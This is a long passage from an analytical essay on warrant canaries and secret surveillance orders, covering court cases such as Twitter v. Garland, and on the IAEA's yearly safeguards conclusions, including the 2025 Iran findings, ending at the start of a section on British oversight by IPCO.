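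The theory is weakest at its last step. Even if the government can't force a company to lie, it may still be able to penalize the company for stopping its notice. Suppose a bank clerk agrees to phone a journalist every Friday unless a national security letter has come. If she deliberately misses a call, she tells the journalist as much as if she had called to report the letter. The law forbids recipients to "disclose" a demand, and a judge could easily decide that a silence arranged in advance is a disclosure. Descriptions of canaries make that ruling easier to reach. Gilens (2014), in *The NSA Has Not Been Here*, explains that the public can infer an order when the statement stops. A company that adopts a canary for that purpose can hardly claim later that it meant nothing by its silence.

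Practitioners have been sceptical for this reason. The security researcher Moxie Marlinspike wrote in 2014 that every lawyer he had spoken to expected dropping a canary to have the same legal consequences as an open announcement. Schneier (2015), in *Australia Outlaws Warrant Canaries*, thought courts would be unimpressed. He could also imagine a secret warrant that forbade the recipient to trigger its canary.

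If a court accepted both sides' main points, the company would have no lawful option, since it could neither stop the notice nor be made to continue it. The government would presumably reply that the company had created this problem itself. Wexler's best counterargument is that the government defends gags on the ground that they cover only information it has supplied, but a canary is speech that began before the government made contact. She also accepts that if judges upheld gags as prior restraints, the most suspect kind of speech restriction, they would probably uphold forced canaries too.

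### How much a lapse reveals

The value of a canary to customers depends on how often companies let one lapse for innocent reasons. Suppose that a small provider has a 2 per cent chance of receiving a secret order in a given year. If it receives one, it has an 80 per cent chance of dropping its canary. If it doesn't, the canary has a 3 per cent chance of lapsing through neglect. These rates are invented, because nobody has the data to measure the real ones.

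Out of 10,000 such providers, 200 receive an order and 160 of them drop their canaries. Of the other 9,800, 294 forget to update theirs. Customers therefore see 454 lapsed canaries, of which 160, or about 35 per cent, are due to orders. In symbols:

P(order | lapse) = (0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.03) ≈ 0.35

A lapsed canary makes it much more likely that the provider has received an order, but neglect is still the more likely explanation. Of the 9,546 canaries that remain in place, 40 belong to providers that have received an order. A live canary therefore lowers the chance of an order from 2 per cent to about 0.4 per cent.

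Careless upkeep quickly destroys the signal:

| Yearly chance of lapse through neglect | Chance that a lapse means an order | Chance of an order behind a live canary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 77% | 0.4% |
| 3% | 35% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 14% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 8% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 2% | 2% |

In the last row, companies abandon their canaries as often without an order as with one, so customers learn nothing from a lapse.

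Frequent updates warn customers sooner but give the company more chances to forget one. If the 3 per cent chance of an innocent lapse applied to each quarterly update instead of the whole year, the yearly chance would be about 11 per cent, and only about 12 per cent of lapses would mean an order. Customers can judge a lapse more reliably by waiting, because a forgetful company can restore its notice and a company under a gag can't do so honestly. If nine in ten neglectful companies repaired their canaries within a month and no gagged company did, about 84 per cent of the canaries still missing after that month would mean an order. But those companies' customers would have used a monitored service for another month.

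The 80 per cent figure also matters, and it depends on unsettled law. If lawyers advised against dropping canaries and only 10 per cent of companies with orders did so, a lapse would mean an order 6 per cent of the time. A live canary would lower the chance of an order only from 2 per cent to 1.9 per cent. A canary is also of little use at a company like Google, which receives secret demands all the time, because it can signal only the first one.

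### What happened after well-known canaries disappeared

The best-known false alarm involved Apple's canary. On 5 November 2013 the company reported that it had never received an order under Section 215, the business-records power that had been used to collect Verizon's call records. On 18 September 2014 the technology site GigaOm noticed that the statement was missing from Apple's two most recent reports. Wexler thinks a change in Apple's reporting format was probably the cause. She dates the removal to 18 September, but that was when GigaOm's article appeared. An earlier report had already left the statement out, so even a company as closely watched as Apple could drop a canary without immediate notice.

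Pinterest's change was more informative. From July 2013, its quarterly reports included the line "National Security: 0". In 2015 the figure became 0–249, and Pinterest began to report it half-yearly. This is the format the law provides for companies under a gag, so the change was unlikely to be an employee's oversight. EFF reviewed the change in 2016 and found that it strongly implied, but did not prove, that Pinterest had received a demand.

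Reddit's canary was missing from the transparency report it released at the end of March 2016. The next day, Schneier (2016), in *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died*, stated as fact that Reddit had received a national security letter. The deletion is reason to suspect a secret demand, but it doesn't show which kind. Schneier was more persuasive in arguing that users could do little with the news, since they didn't know whether the demand concerned one account or millions, whether Reddit was fighting it or how long the secrecy would last.

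Silent Circle, which sold encrypted communications, removed its canary that July and called this a business decision. That may well have been true, but a company under a gag order would also have had reason to say the same thing.

The suspicion proved correct in the case of Riseup, a volunteer-run collective in Seattle that provides email and other services to activists. Riseup failed to update its canary in late 2016, and rumours spread, including an alarm on a Reddit forum about a single changed character in its signing key. It later emerged that the collective had received sealed warrants from a court. Any user who had guessed a national security letter was wrong, because judges don't issue those. Riseup has since published a new canary, but it no longer states that the collective is free of gag orders, so users can't rely on it to learn of another one.

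Companies can send a similar signal without a canary. Ladar Levison shut down his secure email service, Lavabit, in 2013 and posted a message saying that laws passed by Congress kept him from speaking freely. Within weeks of the secret orders, journalists had worked out roughly what had happened. Wexler expects engineers to build such signals into their products. If a company advertises that it can't unlock its customers' phones and suddenly withdraws the claim, customers may conclude that the government has forced it to weaken its security.

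### Why Canary Watch closed

In 2015 EFF and four partners, among them the Freedom of the Press Foundation and New York University's law school, set up Canary Watch, a website to record canaries and report changes to them. It listed eleven canaries at first, fifty within four months and almost seventy by the time the partners closed it in May 2016. EFF wrote that the project had met its goals and that nobody had received a court order or government request to shut it down.

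According to EFF's account of the year's work, warrant canaries were hard to monitor. Companies published them as web pages, PDFs and even images. Some companies updated theirs daily, others once a year, and some never. Web addresses changed without warning, updates came days or weeks late, and some canaries disappeared and then returned unchanged. Automated monitoring was therefore unreliable, and the watchers had many false alarms.

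EFF gives no count of late or missing updates, so we can't use its experience to replace the example's neglect rate with a real one. Its description suggests, though, that 3 per cent would be optimistic for canaries in general. A well-kept canary can still be informative, but customers need to know how reliably the company has updated it before they can interpret a lapse.

A standard format would have made canaries easier to monitor. The Dutch foundation NLnet approved a grant for a project to standardise and automate them, with a start date of December 2021. According to NLnet's *Canarytail* page, the work did not take place as planned.

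### Australia's ban on saying that there is no warrant

Australia avoided the question of what a canary's silence discloses by banning the canary statement itself. In 2015 it passed a law requiring telecommunications companies to store data about their customers' communications. Officials who want to use this data to identify a journalist's source need a "journalist information warrant". Section 182A makes it a crime to disclose "the existence or non-existence" of such a warrant, with a penalty of two years in prison, according to Schneier. A 1995 law had already used similar wording for interception warrants.

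A company can't keep a canary about these warrants, because the notice would be illegal even while it was true. The ban is effective and easy to apply, since no judge has to decide what a missing notice meant. But companies and journalists with nothing to reveal lose the right to say so. The ban covers only particular kinds of warrant, so it doesn't outlaw every canary in Australia.

Schneier expected similar wording in future American surveillance bills. But the USA FREEDOM Act, which Congress passed a few months later, set reporting rules only for companies already under a nondisclosure order and did not forbid anyone else from saying "none".

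### How the courts came to accept gag orders

In the United States, the legal position of canaries depends on how far the government may gag the recipients of its demands. Judges were hostile to the early gags. After the ruling in *Doe v. Ashcroft*, a federal appeals court in New York held in *Doe v. Mukasey* (2008) that the gag on national security letters could stand only if the FBI told each recipient that it could object and, if the recipient did, the government went to court to justify the secrecy. Wexler notes that this safeguard works only while few recipients object. The government had said that the FBI could not function if it had to seek review for a large share of its letters.

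In March 2013 Susan Illston, a federal judge in California, ruled that the gags violated the First Amendment. She objected that they barred recipients from disclosing that they had received a letter, even when keeping its contents secret would have been enough. Congress revised the law in 2015, and the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, upheld the new version under strict scrutiny in *In re National Security Letter* (2017, amended in 2022). The judges relied on the FBI's duty to consider each recipient individually, which could include considering the size of its customer base, and on courts' power to end a gag that was no longer necessary.

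That case was about single letters. Twitter's lawsuit asked whether the government could also restrict totals, including a total of zero.

### Twitter's attempt to publish its zeros

On 1 April 2014 Twitter sent the FBI a draft report on the national security demands it had received in the second half of 2013. Twitter had not been a party to the settlement that created the bands that January, and it wanted to publish much more detail than the bands allowed. The draft gave exact numbers of national security letters and FISA orders, including any zeros for particular kinds of FISA order. It also gave narrower ranges, of 100 for each type of demand and 25 for all demands combined. These ranges started at 1 instead of 0 so that readers could tell whether a company had received any demands.

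The FBI replied in September that the figures were classified. It offered to let Twitter say instead that the government's demands affected only an "infinitesimally small percentage" of its users. Twitter sued on 7 October 2014. Kaufman pointed out that the word "zero" appeared repeatedly in the complaint. He suspected that the government had little interest in a service whose posts were mostly public, and that Twitter wanted to publicize that lack of interest.

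He also noticed that Twitter asked for permission before it published anything, whereas observers had assumed that the first canary case would involve a company that wanted to take down a notice while the government tried to keep it up. Asking first spared Twitter a fight over a live investigation, but Twitter also gave up the strong argument that the government was forcing it to lie.

The case took more than nine years. The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, at first refused to rule for the government because its evidence did not show that the restrictions were narrow enough. The government then submitted more detailed secret declarations, and she ruled in its favor. Twitter's lead lawyer passed a background check but never saw the declarations, because the FBI decided that helping a private company sue the government was not a reason to see classified material.

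In *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023), three Ninth Circuit judges unanimously upheld the result. Judge Daniel Bress, who wrote the main opinion, treated the limit on totals as an aggregate version of the gag on individual letters, so he applied strict scrutiny again. Nobody disputed that national security was a compelling interest, so the outcome depended on whether a less restrictive rule would have protected it equally well.

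Bress concluded that it would not. The FBI official Jay Tabb had explained in a public declaration that exact figures would show adversaries when surveillance on Twitter grew or shrank, whether the government was collecting the contents of messages, and whether Twitter had received a particular type of order at all. If Twitter won, Tabb added, other companies would publish similar figures, and adversaries could combine them. Judges had now tested this familiar mosaic argument against secret evidence, and Bress wrote that his analysis depended "principally" on the classified material. Like readers of an inspectorate's summary verdict, outsiders therefore know that independent people examined the evidence and found it convincing, but they can't check whether it justified bands of the present width.

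Judge Lawrence VanDyke agreed with the result but thought the public declarations were sufficient. He also explained that the lowest band includes zero because, if it began at one, an adversary could tell whether the government was collecting from a service or had recently started to.

Twitter had also argued that the government should follow the procedure the Supreme Court set for film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which requires them to go to court promptly and prove their case. Bress held that these rules did not apply, because Twitter wanted to publish information it had received in confidence from the government. He compared the company to a grand jury witness, who may repeat his own testimony afterwards but can be forbidden to reveal what other witnesses said.

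EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, called the ruling "a new low in judicial deference". This seems fairer as a criticism of the outcome than of the process, since Gonzalez Rogers had rejected the government's first attempt and made it produce better evidence. But the delay was a serious problem. Bress described the restraint before judicial review as relatively brief because Twitter had sued within four weeks, but his decision came almost nine years after Twitter submitted the draft.

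Twitter, by then called X Corp., asked the Supreme Court to require the *Freedman* procedure and a test tougher than strict scrutiny. SCOTUSblog's *X Corp. v. Garland* (2024) records that the Court declined to hear the case on 8 January 2024. The figures Twitter wanted to publish were ten years old at that point. The refusal set no national precedent, but it left the Ninth Circuit's ruling in force.

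### Who may still say "none"

In 2014 the government seemed to doubt that a company that had received no secret demands could say so. According to Twitter's complaint, government lawyers had said in private talks that the settlement bound Twitter as a "similarly situated" company, even if it only wanted to report zero demands. The government took a narrower position before the Supreme Court. In *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, Prelogar, Boynton and colleagues (2024) wrote that the restrictions apply only to those under a nondisclosure duty, not to the general population. This is a statement by lawyers, not a ruling, but it fits the text of the law, and companies such as Automattic have relied on the same reading.

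A company under a nondisclosure order loses the freedom to say "none", even about kinds of orders it has never received. For example, if an email provider has received one national security letter and no FISA orders, and reports separate figures in bands of 500, it has to publish 0–499 for letters, for FISA content orders and for other FISA orders, along with three bands for the accounts concerned. It may not say that it has received no FISA orders, even though the letter had nothing to do with FISA. This was part of what Twitter wanted to change. Bress wrote that Twitter had received both letters and FISA orders, but Prelogar and colleagues would neither confirm nor deny that it had received any FISA orders.

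The hardest case is a company whose canary is still posted when its first order arrives. Twitter's case did not decide whether the government could force such a company to keep the notice up. Bress's comparison with the grand jury suggests how a court might reason. A company knows for itself that it has received nothing, just as a witness knows their own testimony. Once an order arrives, the new fact comes from the government, and the company reveals it by dropping the notice. On that reasoning, a judge could punish the company for dropping the notice without ordering it to lie. A judge more concerned about compelled lies could reach the opposite result, and the Twitter ruling would not prevent that.

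The bands can't fully hide this first order either. EFF argues that a company that uses a band must have received at least one demand, because otherwise it would have no duty to follow the government's formula. This inference is reasonable when a company switches from "none" to a band, as Pinterest did. It is weaker for a company that has always used a band, since a cautious lawyer might recommend the official format from the start. VanDyke's reason for including zero is therefore strongest for companies that have received demands before, because the band hides whether any came in the latest period and of what type.

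### Recent canaries and the AI companies

Companies and foundations have kept using canaries since Canary Watch closed, with the same problems. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the cryptocurrency network of that name, removed the canary from its website in February 2024. According to a note attached to the change in the site's code, a state authority had made a "voluntary enquiry" and required confidentiality. Readers learned much more from this note than they would have from an ordinary lapse, because it ruled out neglect and indicated that the foundation was not responding to a compulsory order. A company under an American gag order could hardly publish such a note.

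Automattic's half-yearly entries of "None" come closest to a well-kept canary. Because they are part of a routine report, Automattic is probably less likely to neglect them than a separate notice.

OpenAI and Anthropic report national security demands in bands instead of saying "none". By EFF's reasoning, this means each company has received at least one demand, but both may have preferred the official format. Neither can use a canary for these demands while it reports in bands that include zero, because its customers would see the same figure before and after the first demand.

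## The IAEA's yearly conclusions on nuclear safeguards

The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2025. For 75 of them, it reached its broader conclusion that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful activities. For another 95, it concluded only that declared nuclear material had stayed in peaceful activities, and for 11 it reached no conclusion. It reached a mixed conclusion for one state, and the other eight have agreements that cover only part of their nuclear material. These figures come from *国際原子力機関（ＩＡＥＡ）による「２０２５年版保障措置声明」の公表* (2026), a summary of the Safeguards Statement for 2025 by Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority.

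By mid-2025 the IAEA had agreements in force with 191 states, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The extra state is evidently North Korea, where inspectors have not worked since 2009.

### The agreements behind each conclusion

The conclusions the agency can draw about a state depend on which agreements the state has signed. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires every member without nuclear weapons to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which opens all its peaceful nuclear material to inspection. An additional protocol gives inspectors more information and lets them visit more places, such as a workshop that makes centrifuge parts. A small quantities protocol suspends many of the usual checks in a state with little or no nuclear material.

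Only a state with both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol can receive the broader conclusion. The table's figures for 2025 come from the Japanese regulator, those for 2024 from the IAEA, and those for 2023 from *IAEA 2024年版保障措置声明*, a summary by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency.

| Agreements in force | Conclusion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful activities | 74 | 75 | 75 |
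| The same | Declared material stayed in peaceful activities; evaluation continues | 62 | 61 | 63 |
| Comprehensive agreement only | Declared material stayed in peaceful activities | 45 | 31 | 32 |
| Comprehensive agreement only | Split between facilities | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated small quantities protocol | None | 0 | 15 | 11 |
| Voluntary agreements of the five nuclear-weapon states | Material at selected facilities stayed in peaceful activities or left safeguards as agreed | 5 | 5 | 5 |
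| Agreements on particular items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | Items under safeguards stayed in peaceful activities | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In 2024, 182 states had comprehensive agreements, in groups of 75, 61, 31 and 15. The remaining eight received conclusions that sound reassuring but cover very little. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States let the agency choose facilities from a list, and in 2024 the agency applied safeguards at ten of them. India, Israel and Pakistan are outside the NPT, and their agreements cover only specified facilities and materials. Israel's favorable conclusion therefore does not rule out a nuclear arsenal.

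The agency's totals look worse for 2024 than for 2023 because it changed its own rule, not because it lost confidence in more than a dozen countries. It stopped drawing conclusions about states with the original small quantities protocol, which made its statement more honest. That protocol, written in 1974, frees a state from giving the agency an initial report on its nuclear material and suspends the agency's right to verify anything there. The Board of Governors decided in 2005 that this was a weakness and approved a stricter text, but the agency kept drawing conclusions about states with the old protocol for almost two decades. For 2018, Saudi Arabia, which still had one, received the same wording as Brazil, where inspectors were checking a uranium enrichment plant.

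### What the Board receives and what the public receives

The agency prepares the Safeguards Implementation Report for the 35 governments on its Board, and other member states can obtain it. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (IAEA, 2019), which leaked in full, shows how much of the text the agency normally withholds. On the cover, the Director General asks the Board to release the Safeguards Statement, which fills less than two pages, and a 19-page background text that explains the conclusions, names the states in each group and describes difficult cases.

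The request leaves out at least 70 pages, which cover problems with national accounting systems and, for each state, the cost of safeguards, the amount of material and the number of inspections. Some of these details change how a reader would understand the public conclusions. The agency gave Ukraine the broader conclusion for 2018, but a footnote to the restricted part recorded that inspectors had not made a planned check at a research reactor in Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. The conclusion therefore depended on the agency's judgement, which may well have been right, that nothing it knew raised a proliferation concern despite the missed check.

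The restricted pages also show where the agency concentrates its effort. The 59 states with an additional protocol but no broader conclusion held 0.6 per cent of the nuclear material under safeguards but accounted for 16 per cent of inspectors' days in the field. Iran, which had the same conclusion in that year's public statement as Haiti and the Marshall Islands, accounted for €17 million, or 14 per cent, of the costs the agency allocated to particular states.

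The legal reason for the split is a confidentiality clause in the agency's model for comprehensive safeguards agreements. The clause requires the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets and, with two exceptions, forbids it to publish or pass on information it obtains through safeguards. The agency may give specific information about a state to the Board and to staff who need it, but only as far as its safeguards duties require. It may also publish summarised information about nuclear material under safeguards if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree. The agency's Statute separately forbids employees to reveal secrets they learn at work.

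This clause covers far more than blueprints, since even the number of visits to a country is arguably information obtained through safeguards. Because the clause protects the state, the state can waive much of the secrecy. Japan's regulator, for example, publicises the IAEA's conclusion about Japan every year and sends it, with the results of safeguards work there, to the national Atomic Energy Commission.

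### From a storeroom check to a conclusion about a country

Take a plant that makes reactor fuel. The government gives the agency the plant's design and an inventory of its nuclear material, then reports later changes. The operator periodically measures everything on site, and the agency compares the result with what the books imply:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

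The difference is rarely exactly zero, because scales are imperfect and powder sticks to pipes. The agency has to decide whether it is larger than measurement error would explain.

The IAEA measures nuclear material in significant quantities. One significant quantity is the approximate amount from which the agency can't rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency had 212,814 significant quantities under safeguards in 2018, so losing even a tiny percentage could matter.

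A state evaluation group, a team of agency staff responsible for a particular country, then checks the state's declarations against satellite images, open sources and the inspection results from individual plants. If a government reports no enrichment work but inspectors find enriched particles on a swab from a laboratory, the group has to ask for an explanation and may request a visit to another site. To reach the broader conclusion, the group must have dealt with every anomaly and found no indication of undeclared material or activities.

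The agency decides where to look by working out the routes each state could take to acquire material for a weapon. It classes routes that would take two years or less as near term and those that would take five years or more as long term. It sets higher detection goals for short routes and for routes through sensitive material, such as separated plutonium, and therefore inspects them more. In 2024 the agency finalised a more standardised version of this method for states with the broader conclusion. It reports that the results are consistent and reproducible, and that almost all of these states can expect the same number of field visits or fewer.

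Once the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion for a state, it can inspect the state's declared plants less intensively, because it considers the state less likely to have secret facilities that could process diverted material. This frees inspectors for other work. It also means that a mistaken conclusion could make a later diversion easier, so the agency repeats the evaluation every year.

### Why "no indication of diversion" is weaker than "no diversion"

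In its statement for 2018, the agency said it had "found no indication" of diversion of nuclear material and "on this basis" concluded that the material had remained in peaceful activities. How well this finding supports the conclusion depends on how likely the agency would have been to notice a diversion.

Suppose a store holds 100 sealed containers and the operator has secretly emptied five. If inspectors open ten at random, the chance that they find at least one empty container is:

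1 − C(95,10) / C(100,10) ≈ 42 per cent

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k containers from n. A report of "no indication" would be more likely than a discovery. Inspectors would have to open 37 containers to raise the chance of discovery above 90 per cent.

Large plants that handle plutonium in liquid or powder form are harder to check, because inspectors can't simply count items. A reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year might have a standard error of 1 per cent, or 80 kilograms, in its yearly balance. If the agency accepts false alarms 5 per cent of the time, a loss would have to be about 3.3 standard errors, or 263 kilograms, for the agency to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. That amount is 33 significant quantities. The agency therefore uses cameras, other monitoring and more frequent balances at such plants, instead of relying on a yearly balance.

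The value of a clean result also depends on how suspicious one was beforehand. If p is the earlier probability of a diversion and d is the chance that inspectors would detect it, then the probability that a diversion has happened despite a clean result is:

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

This ignores false alarms. With an invented starting probability of 5 per cent, the results are:

| Chance that the checks would detect a diversion | Remaining probability of diversion after a clean result |
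|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 4.0% |
| 0% | 5.0% |

In the last row, inspectors have no chance of finding anything, so a clean result is no evidence of compliance. States with the original small quantities protocol were close to this case, although the agency could still use satellite images and open sources. The agency describes how it sets its detection goals but does not publish the targets for each country. It has good reason to withhold them, since a government that wanted to cheat could pick the route with the lowest target. But without those targets, the public can't tell which row of the table a verdict belongs in.

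Inspectors can sometimes detect the removal of nuclear material they can't physically reach. At Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, they had re-verified only about 80 per cent of the nuclear material by the end of 2018. The rest was inside three wrecked reactors. Cameras, radiation detectors and frequent short-notice inspections made it very hard to remove material unnoticed, so the agency could reasonably be confident about the material it couldn't measure. Japan kept the broader conclusion, which it has received every year since 2003.

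### What earlier conclusions missed in Iraq, South Korea and Egypt

Iraq had a comprehensive agreement throughout the 1980s, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha. They checked the declared material, mainly fuel for research reactors, and reported no diversion. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium, including work at Tuwaitha in buildings near the ones visited before the war. The Board found Iraq in non-compliance that July.

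The earlier conclusions were largely accurate about the reactor fuel, but they were a very poor guide to whether Iraq was trying to build a bomb, because the agency rarely looked beyond declared sites. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also planned to extract highly enriched uranium from the safeguarded fuel to build a weapon quickly. Inspectors found the fuel in place that November, but that finding could not have guaranteed that it would still be there in spring. The agency responded to the Iraqi case by developing the additional protocol, which the Board approved in 1997.

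In August 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 without telling the agency. They had produced only about 0.2 grams, enriched to as much as 77 per cent. Inspectors looking for the loss of a significant quantity could easily miss an experiment on this scale. Years of inspections had not uncovered the work, and it came to light because South Korea's additional protocol, which had recently come into force, required wider reporting. The Board expressed serious concern but did not formally find non-compliance.

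Egypt's case reached the Board early in 2005. The agency had found that Egypt had failed to report nuclear material and experiments, including the irradiation of small amounts of uranium. The Director General called the repeated failures a matter of concern, but the Board again made no formal finding. In 2018 South Korea had the broader conclusion, while Egypt, which had no additional protocol, had a conclusion only on declared material. These conclusions reflect each country's agreements and the state of the agency's evaluation that year, so they are not a record of past conduct.

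The IAEA can reach a favorable yearly conclusion about a state while a formal finding against that state is unresolved, as it did with Syria. In 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance over a building at Dair Alzour, destroyed in an air raid, that the agency thought was very likely an undeclared reactor. Syria had still not answered the agency's questions in 2018. That year the agency concluded that Syria's declared material had stayed in peaceful activities, and it explained the dispute in the public background text.

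### Iran's clean verdict, two days before a finding of non-compliance

The Board discussed the report for 2024 on 10 June 2025. Iran was among the states for which the agency had concluded that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. It had no additional protocol in force, and its nuclear programme was too large for a small quantities protocol, so it must have been one of the 31 states in the table.

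On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. It also found that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion of nuclear material", according to the resolution quoted in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites the next day. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) also dates the finding to June 2025. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) instead dates it to June 2026 and presents it as a result of Iran's refusal to cooperate after the attacks.

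The two findings can be reconciled because the yearly conclusion covered only what Iran had declared, while the non-compliance finding concerned Iran's failure to explain nuclear material and activities at places it had never declared. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) identifies three such places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, and links them to a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. In 2024, Iran had denied that there had been any nuclear material or activity at Lavisan-Shian.

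Even for declared material, the conclusion was less reassuring than it looked. *IAEA's Report for 2024 on Safeguards in Iran* (2025), a condensed version of the public background text, mentions an unresolved discrepancy between the amount of uranium Iran had declared and the amount inspectors had verified at one facility. Iran had also barred several experienced inspectors, which affected checks at its enrichment plants. The agency wrote in the same text that it could not give an assurance that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful. The agency had therefore disclosed the problem, but someone who read only the two-page statement would have missed it.

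After the attacks of June 2025, the agency could no longer check even the declared material. Seven of the damaged facilities had held declared nuclear material. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent when the attacks began, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. At 60 per cent, the stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors returned to many undamaged sites later that year, but Iran has not let them into the damaged ones.

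In January 2026 the agency warned Iran that without reports and access, it could not conclude that no material had been diverted. Iran replied that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In its statement for 2025, the agency therefore concluded that declared material at Iran's undamaged facilities stayed in peaceful activities, but it drew no conclusion for material at several attacked facilities and called the situation a proliferation concern. Japan's regulator does not name Iran in its summary, but the EU (2026) did in its statement to the Board.

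The split preserves findings that would have been lost if the agency had given no conclusion for the whole country. It also makes the verdict weaker than one covering a single undivided stock, because uranium can be moved. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but the images couldn't show what the vehicles carried. By June the agency had lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, meaning it could no longer rely on earlier checks to know where the material was. This is the main difference from Fukushima, where inspectors also couldn't reach some material but never stopped monitoring the site.

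Readers need to know why a conclusion is missing before they infer anything from its absence. For 2025 the agency drew no conclusion for 11 states because they had outdated protocols meant for countries with hardly any nuclear material, and none for part of Iran because it could not account for enough uranium for several bombs. War also affected the conclusion for Ukraine. The EU reported that the agency again could not draw the broader conclusion there because it could not verify certain declared material, though it had found nothing that suggested a proliferation concern. Ukraine therefore received the same conclusion as states whose first full evaluation was still under way.

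### Whether the agency should publish more

Pierre Goldschmidt ran the safeguards department when the South Korean and Egyptian cases came to light. He has since argued that the Board should have found both states in non-compliance, and that states' failures need to be reported promptly and plainly. Trevor Findlay, an Australian scholar who has long studied the agency, has criticised its culture of confidentiality. Mark Hibbs, a nuclear journalist and later an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, followed an earlier dispute over how the agency tailors inspections to each state. Some governments suspected that the method would let the agency treat states differently for political reasons. Hibbs thought the agency had explained the plan to them poorly.

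Their concerns point to different remedies. If the Board is too lenient, publishing the evidence would let outsiders see when it has ignored a serious failure. If governments distrust the method, the agency needs to explain how it evaluates states, which it can do without revealing anything about a particular plant. The agency made some progress on this in August 2025, when it published an outline of its revised method after consulting 25 Board members and other interested governments.

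States have serious reasons to resist fuller publication. In 2004 Brazil screened parts of its centrifuges from inspectors to protect the design. If the agency published more, states could restrict inspectors further, and the agency could lose more evidence than the public gained. Leaks can also endanger people. Iranian officials have accused the agency of passing on the names of scientists whom assassins later killed. This is unproven, but a government that believed the accusation would be reluctant to give the agency more names.

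The fear of politicisation is harder to assess, because formal findings already involve a political vote. In September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight countries abstaining. In a joint statement, Russia, China and Iran objected that the decision "risks politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter". Iran itself said that safe access to the damaged plants was impossible, so the inspectors' inability to enter them was not in dispute. Countries disagreed over who was to blame and what should follow, and withholding the technical details would not have settled either question.

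Secrecy has not kept the documents out of public view. Joyner (2018), in *2017 IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report*, posted a full report that he had received from a source in Vienna who wanted greater transparency. The same website published the next two editions, in *2018 IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report* (2019) and *2019 IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report* (2020). Bloomberg used the 2018 edition to report that snap inspections in Iran had jumped, when the United States had left the 2015 nuclear deal and was putting pressure on Tehran. That was useful to people who argued that inspectors had good access in Iran. Leakers can choose when to release a report and who receives it, so leaks may be more political than annual publication regardless of who benefits.

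The agency also writes separate reports on Iran for the Board, usually every quarter. They are far more detailed than the yearly statement and list individual facilities, quantities of uranium and unanswered letters. They are confidential at first, but journalists often obtain them the day the agency issues them. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* (2026) shows that Reuters had the report of 27 February 2026 that same day. The press also had the report dated 4 June on the day of issue, according to CNA's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites* (2026). The Board officially released that report six days later, on 10 June.

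These country reports show that the Board can release detailed findings when it wants to. Iran is a special case, because the Board and the Security Council have asked for regular reports on its compliance, and few governments would accept such exposure for a routine inspection. But a large part of the restricted yearly report covers the agency's own work, such as how many inspections it made, what they cost and which planned checks it missed. The case for publishing that material is strong, at least after a delay and with the figures for small groups of facilities combined. Publishing the detection targets for each state would be a mistake, because it would mainly help governments that wanted to cheat.

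## Checking a figure when the records stay secret

If ODNI reports that the FBI used 7,413 search terms for Americans and the true number is 12,000, readers can't tell from the report that the figure is wrong. The same would be true of the IAEA's inspection counts if it published them. Readers can sometimes catch an error when one figure conflicts with another, as they could have with Microsoft's mistaken jump in FISA orders. But to find a plausible error, someone has to compare the total with the secret records.

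A government can let an inspector read the records, or have several organisations count the same events separately. The organisations can also use cryptography to add up their figures without showing them to each other. The public has to trust different people under each method, and none of them reliably catches an event that nobody wrote down.

### An inspector who can read the files

In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, oversees the use of covert powers by about 600 public bodies, from MI5 to local councils. His office, IPCO, sends inspectors to read secret files, and its Judicial Commissioners must approve many of the most intrusive warrants. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) reports 363,656 warrants and authorisations for 2024. About 95 per cent were for communications data, such as who called whom or who owns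 a telephone number. IPCO made 393 inspections, 36 of them at the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence.

The table includes errors made by MI5, the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) and GCHQ, which intercepts communications. The 2023 figures for serious errors come from IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report*.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Warrants and authorisations | 337,615 | 363,656 |
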